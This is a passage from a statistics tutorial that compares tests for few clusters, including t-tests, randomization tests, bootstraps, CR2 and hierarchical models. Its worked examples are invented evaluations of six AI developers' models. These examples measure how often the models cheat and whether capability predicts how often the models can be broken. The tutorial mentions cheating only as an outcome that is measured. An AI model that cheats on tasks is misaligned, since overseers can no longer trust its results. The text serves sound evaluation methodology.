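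The textbook t-test assumes that all six numbers are equally noisy, which is unlikely for developers with different numbers of models. Ibragimov and Müller justify using it anyway with a theorem by Bakirov and Székely. If the estimates are independent and normal with the same mean, unequal variances can only lower the false-alarm rate of a two-sided test, provided its level is 8.3% or less. This holds for two or more clusters, and also for many heavy-tailed distributions, such as Student's t. If the developers are equally noisy, the t-test has the most power of any test that has the same guarantee and whose result does not depend on the units of measurement.

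The protection against unequal noise also makes the test less likely to detect an effect when one developer's change is far larger than all the others. That change dominates both the mean and the standard error, so as it grows, t approaches 1 or −1. Suppose the first developer's cheating rate had fallen by 80 points instead of 30. The average fall would be larger, but t would shrink in magnitude to −2.16 and p would rise from 0.019 to 0.083, so the finding would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

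### Sign changes without normality

*Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2016) describes a randomization test that starts from the same six estimates but assumes only that they are independent and symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains how to run it. The analyst estimates the effect separately in each cluster, subtracts the hypothesised value, multiplies the difference by the square root of the cluster's number of observations, and counts sign patterns of the results.

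When the six developers are equally large, the wild cluster bootstrap reduces to this same count, so p is again 4/64 = 0.0625 and the confidence interval again runs from −30 to +3. Cai and colleagues prove that studentizing never changes this test's result, even when clusters differ in size.

The t-test and the randomization test fall on opposite sides of 5% because only the t-test assumes normality. If the changes are normal, one small rise alongside five large falls is weak evidence against a real effect. The randomization test assumes only that the changes are symmetric, so even a small rise keeps its p-value above 5%. Assuming normality also adds power. If the true average change were −17 points and the developers' changes were normal with the standard deviation estimated here, 12.2 points, the t-test would reject 78% of the time and the randomization test 60%. Part of that gap exists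 because the randomization test's actual false-alarm rate with six clusters is 3.1%, not 5%.

The t-test depends more on normality when there are fewer developers. With only the first two, whose changes are −30 and −26, the mean is −28, the standard error is 2, and p = 0.045, while the randomization test gives p = 0.5. Two numbers contain almost no information about the shape of a distribution, so the significant result comes from assuming normality, under which two draws rarely land so close together and so far from zero. If the changes were uniform between −c and c, the 5% test on two developers would give false alarms 7.3% of the time. If each change were +c or −c with equal probability, it would do so half the time. With six developers, the test gives false alarms in only 3.1% of cases when changes are +c or −c, so assuming normality is much less risky.

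Extra runs do little to justify it when a developer has only two or three models. Both tests also assume symmetry, so neither solves the problem of a prompt that occasionally backfires badly. An evaluator has to choose one test before seeing the results, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value exposes the result to the weaknesses of both.

Canay, Romano and Shaikh compared the two tests by simulation with eight clusters. When all eight were equally noisy, the t-test had slightly more power. When four had a tenth of the noise of the other four, the randomization test was better at detecting small effects and the t-test was better at detecting large ones.

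### Developers with different model ranges

Both tests drop the wild cluster bootstrap's requirement that the regressors be similar in every cluster. Cai and colleagues show that the difference arises because the randomization test, which can start from the same restricted residuals as the bootstrap, divides each cluster's contribution by that cluster's own variation in the regressors before changing any signs. Any error in estimating a control's coefficient then cancels within each cluster, even if the control behaves differently at each developer.

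This division can also do harm. In the invented comparison of capability with break rates, six developers had slopes of −0.10, −0.12, −0.30, −0.05, −0.20 and +0.50, the last from two nearly identical models. The unstudentized bootstrap gave that last developer almost no weight and produced p = 0.0625. The randomization test instead multiplies each slope by the square root of the developer's number of models, which makes the noisy +0.50 the largest of the six terms and gives p = 34/64 = 0.53. The t-test on the slopes gives p = 0.71.

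When the analyst can reasonably guess the variances, Ibragimov and Müller suggest dividing each estimate by its guessed variance before running the t-test. If models' errors are about equally large, the variance of a developer's slope is inversely proportional to the spread of its models' capability scores, so dividing by the variance recovers the contributions used in the bootstrap. On these contributions, the t-test gives p = 0.076 and the sign-change test gives p = 0.0625. The weights depend only on the capability scores, so the analyst can fix them before measuring any break rates. They are valid for testing whether the slope is zero at every developer, but testing another common value requires subtracting it from each slope first.

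Both tests also need an estimate from every cluster. This is no problem when comparing prompts that every developer's models receive. But a slope across models can't be estimated for a developer with only one model, and the effect of being made by developer A can't be estimated within any developer, because it never varies there. Controls can cause the same problem. For example, a separate effect for each release date, shared by all developers, would absorb all the variation in capability at a developer that never released two models on the same day. Cai and colleagues suggest replacing such effects with a linear trend for each cluster, but this still fails for a developer whose models' capability rose linearly over time.

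Their other remedy is to merge clusters until each merged cluster contains the necessary variation, and *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) is about how to do this. For a comparison between two groups of developers, merging would reduce the six clusters to at most three. Cai and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of measuring each cluster against the whole-sample average, because all the estimates would then contain the same average and would no longer be independent.

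Ibragimov and Müller's *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters* extends the t-test to comparisons between two groups. Suppose the first three of the six developers publish their models' weights and the other three do not, and we want to know whether the instruction works better on open models. The average changes are −26 and −8, a gap of 18 points with a standard error of 6.5. The usual t-test with 4 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.05. To allow for unequal variances, Ibragimov and Müller set the degrees of freedom to the size of the smaller group minus one, which is 2 here, and p rises to 0.11. This test can be extremely cautious. In simulations by Hagemann, its false-alarm rate ranged from 4.95% down to 0.018% as the clusters' noise levels varied, and the adjusted permutation test detected small differences far more often.

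### Correcting the standard error

Other methods keep the regression on all the data and correct its cluster-robust standard error, which tends to be too low because residuals understate the true errors, especially in clusters with a large influence on the estimate. Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed two corrections in 2002. The first, usually called CR2, scales up each cluster's residuals just enough to make the variance estimate unbiased when the errors are independent and have equal variance. The second scales them up more and amounts to a cluster jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn and measures how much the results vary.

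Leaving out each of the six developers in turn gives averages of −14.4, −15.2, −16.0, −16.8, −18.6 and −21.0. Their squared deviations from −17 add up to 29.6, and multiplying by 5/6, the jackknife's scaling factor for six clusters, gives a variance of 24.7. The standard error is 4.97, the same as in the t-test. CR2 also gives 4.97, because all these corrections reduce to the textbook formula when clusters are equal.

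The standard errors differ when one cluster dominates. In the capability example, the first developer has 53% of the total spread, and leaving it out changes the slope a great deal. The ordinary cluster-robust standard error is 0.0178, the CR2 standard error is 0.0184 and the jackknife standard error is 0.0200. These figures count the six developers that contribute and omit the small adjustment for the number of models. The change in the threshold is more important. Bell and McCaffrey, and later James Pustejovsky and Elizabeth Tipton, compare the CR2 statistic with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom depend on the regressors. With six equal developers, the formula gives 5 degrees of freedom. In the capability example it gives about 2.0, because more than half the information comes from one developer, and the 5% threshold rises from 2.57 to more than 4.3.

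*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* uses the jackknife to build new versions of the wild cluster bootstrap. The changes include using the jackknife standard error in the t statistic and correcting the residuals before changing their signs, so that the artificial data vary as much as the real data do. In the paper's simulations, the new versions performed better than the old ones, sometimes much better, particularly when clusters varied greatly in size. A restricted version with corrected residuals did especially well in most settings.

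Correcting the residuals makes no difference to the restricted bootstrap in either invented example, because the only controls are developer intercepts, which each developer's own data determine. Changing the standard error matters only in the unequal case:

| Test | Six equal developers | Capability slope |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust standard error, t distribution | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Jackknife standard error, t distribution | 0.019 | 0.002 |
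| CR2, adjusted degrees of freedom | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| t-test on developers' estimates | 0.019 | 0.71 |
| t-test on estimates weighted by spread | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Randomization test on developers' estimates | 0.0625 | 0.53 |
| Restricted bootstrap, unstudentized | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Restricted bootstrap, studentized | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| Restricted bootstrap, jackknife standard error | 0.0625 | 0.094 |

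When the developers are equal, the choice of test depends on whether to assume normality. When they are unequal, the p-values range from 0.001 to 0.71, and much of that range arises because the methods differ in how much they rely on a slope estimated from two nearly identical models. An evaluator could get almost any answer by choosing among these tests after seeing the results. The jackknife's p-value of 0.002 looks too small, because it comes from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom even though two developers supply 80% of the information.

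Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017), in *Supplement to “Randomization Tests Under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption”*, report false-alarm rates for several of these tests. They split 100 observations over time into 4, 8 or 12 blocks and treated the blocks as clusters. In the design below, observations were independent, but in the second half of the data the errors were about seven times as large and the regressor also varied more. The rates come from 10,000 datasets and tests at the 5% level:

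| Test | 4 clusters | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust standard error, t distribution | 18.1% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| CR2, adjusted degrees of freedom | 4.9% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| t-test on cluster estimates | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Randomization test with a lottery for ties | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.2% |

When the two halves of the data had the same distribution, all four tests rejected in between 4.7% and 5.7% of datasets, so the ordinary standard error fails here because of the unequal clusters. The randomization test reaches 5% with four clusters only because this version decides at random whether to reject when the real statistic ties with the threshold, and few evaluators would want to publish a finding that depended on a random draw. Without that draw, the test never rejects with four clusters, and with eight it rejected in 4.5% of datasets.

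Most of CR2's advantage comes from the degrees of freedom. With eight clusters and moderately strong correlation over time, the test gave false alarms in 4.1 to 8.7% of datasets, depending on the design. Using the same standard error with the normal threshold of 1.96 raised that to 14.7 to 19.2%. At the strongest correlation, neighbouring blocks were no longer close to independent, and CR2's false-alarm rate reached 42.2% with twelve clusters. The t-test on cluster estimates and the randomization test stayed below 6% throughout. Their low rates are reassuring about correlation between neighbouring time blocks. They are less reassuring about developers who all train on the same text, because a shared influence on all six changes would make every test in this section unreliable.

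The wild cluster bootstrap appears only in a second set of simulations, with 50 or 100 clusters, 8 or 12 of them treated. It gave false alarms in 5.4 to 6.1% of datasets, a rate described in the supplement as remarkably good. According to the supplement, the bootstrap could over-reject mildly when clusters differed a lot, and Ibragimov and Müller found dramatic over-rejection in another setting.

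### Randomizing residuals within a developer

*Life After Bootstrap* (Toulis, 2019) treats sign changes as one case of a wider method called residual randomization. The analyst specifies a transformation that would leave the distribution of the errors unchanged. The procedure applies it to the restricted residuals many times and compares the real estimate with the results. When the transformation reverses the signs of whole clusters, the procedure is the same as the unstudentized restricted bootstrap.

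Other transformations can give more arrangements of the same developers' data than sign changes do. In the capability example, the analyst might assume that a developer's models are exchangeable, so that if capability doesn't matter, any of them could have had any other's break rate. The six developers with a slope have 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 models, so their break rates can be rearranged within developers in about 1.66 million ways, compared with 64 sign patterns. A single developer with five models allows 120 rearrangements, enough for a two-sided test at the 5% level. Anything that raises or lowers all of a developer's break rates equally doesn't invalidate the test, because it stays the same in every rearrangement.

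But models that share a base model or a generation of safeguards resemble each other more than they resemble the developer's other models, which breaks the assumption. If a developer's three newest models are both its strongest and the only ones behind a new filter, they count as closer to one comparison than three. Sign changes at the developer level allow a developer's errors to be grouped this way, as long as the developer's total contribution is symmetric.

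Shuffling results within each developer is useless for comparing developers, because it leaves every developer's average unchanged. Toulis gives the simplest example, a regression with only an intercept. Shuffling the errors never changes their mean, so the test is valid but has no power.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model gives each level of the data its own distribution. For the six developers, it might treat their true effects as normal around an overall average with standard deviation τ, and each measured change as a true effect plus noise from the runs. Fitting the model estimates all of these together and pulls each developer's estimate towards the average, more strongly when τ is small. If run noise has a standard deviation of 4 points and τ is 11.5, which fits the observed scatter, the estimate for the sixth developer moves from +3 to +0.8. If τ were 5, it would move to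 −4.8, changing an apparent backfire into an improvement.

AISI has released a framework of this kind, HiBayES, for analysing evaluations with nested data and few observations. Such models suit AI evaluations in many respects because they can represent runs, tasks, models and developers at once, handle missing combinations, and work with success counts directly instead of treating them as normally distributed.

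In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) test whether larger models have a smaller gap between their accuracy in English and in other languages. Their regression gives each model family its own intercept and slope on model size because, they explain, treating related models as independent would make the intervals too narrow. They find no reliable evidence that the gap shrinks with size. The 20 models come from only six organisations, and some of these add little information about the effect of size, since Mistral has one model and Cohere's four Tiny Aya models are all the same size.

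Romanou and colleagues let the effect of model size on accuracy vary by family, but not the effect of size on the language gap, which is the coefficient in question. Their analysis therefore assumes that the gap changes with size in the same way in every family, and its interval for that coefficient may be too narrow. A wider interval would not change their conclusion, because the interval already includes zero. An evaluator testing a prompt on several developers' models would need to let the prompt's effect vary by developer, since a separate intercept for each developer allows only for differences in their models' general level of cheating.

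Having few clusters is still a problem when the model is fitted without a prior. Restricted maximum likelihood, a common method, gives the same standard error as before, 4.97, for the six developers. Software that then uses the normal distribution reports p = 0.0006, whereas a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.019.

A Bayesian version accounts for uncertainty about τ by averaging over its plausible values, but with six developers, the prior still strongly affects which values are plausible. The table below gives 95% intervals for the average effect, assuming run noise of 4 points and no prior information about the average. The half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 5, it gives a 95% probability that τ is below 10 points.

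| Prior for τ | All six developers | First three only |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 2 | −23 to −11 | −31 to −21 |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | −25 to −9 | −32 to −20 |
| Half-normal, scale 10 | −28 to −6 | −35 to −17 |
| Half-normal, scale 20 | −30 to −4 | −38 to −14 |
| Flat | −32 to −2 | −62 to +10 |

With six developers, the widest interval is about 2.7 times as long as the narrowest. All the intervals exclude zero, as the t-test's does, because the model also assumes normally distributed effects. The data partly offset the tightest prior, since changes that scatter by 12 points are unlikely if τ is 2.

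With three developers, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. The first three changes scatter by 4 points, which run noise alone could produce, so they are compatible with a τ of zero and provide little evidence against a large one. The flat prior gives an interval seven times as long as the tightest one, and that interval includes the possibility that the instruction increases cheating. AISI's two developers provide even less information about how much developers differ in general, so the result would mostly reflect the prior.

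An informative prior can help if it is based on evidence, such as how much developers' responses varied in earlier tests of similar prompts. But those tests would usually involve the same few companies, so they might be a poor guide to how a new developer would respond. Without such evidence, an evaluator can report the result under several priors, including at least one that allows large differences between developers.

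### Which test suits which comparison

The table lists the fewest developers with which each method can reject at the 5% level, in a two-sided test unless noted otherwise. A low number is not a recommendation, because the methods that can reject with two developers assume a distribution that two developers cannot confirm. They also need the developers to be independent, except for the hierarchical model, which can include links between developers if the analyst knows them.

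CR2 and the jackknife cannot handle one developer against the rest, because leaving out the singled-out developer leaves nothing to compare.

| Method | What it assumes | Fewest developers | Comparisons it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild cluster bootstrap, restricted, ±1 weights | Sign symmetry, similar regressors | 6 | One prompt on every developer; capability slope with developer intercepts; evenly split groups |
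| Bootstrap with jackknife corrections, ±1 weights | As above, but copes better with unequal clusters | 6 | As above |
| t-test on developers' estimates | Normal estimates, any variances | 2 | One prompt on every developer; capability slope |
| Two-sample t-test on developers' estimates | Normal estimates, any variances | 2 in each group | Group against group |
| Randomization test on developers' estimates | Sign symmetry | 6 | One prompt on every developer; capability slope |
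| CR2, adjusted degrees of freedom | Roughly normal estimates, a working model of the errors | 2 | One prompt on every developer; capability slope; groups of two or more |
| Jackknife standard error, t distribution | Roughly normal estimates, no dominant developer | 2 | As for CR2 |
| Residual randomization within developers | Exchangeable models within each developer | 1, with five models | Capability slope |
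| Permutation of developer labels | Exchangeable developers | One-sided: 20 with one singled out, 7 with two | One developer or a group against the rest |
| Adjusted permutation test | Normal estimates, any variances | 6 in each group | Group against group |
| Bayesian hierarchical model | Usually normal effects, a prior for τ | No minimum | Any, but the prior dominates with two developers or one singled out |
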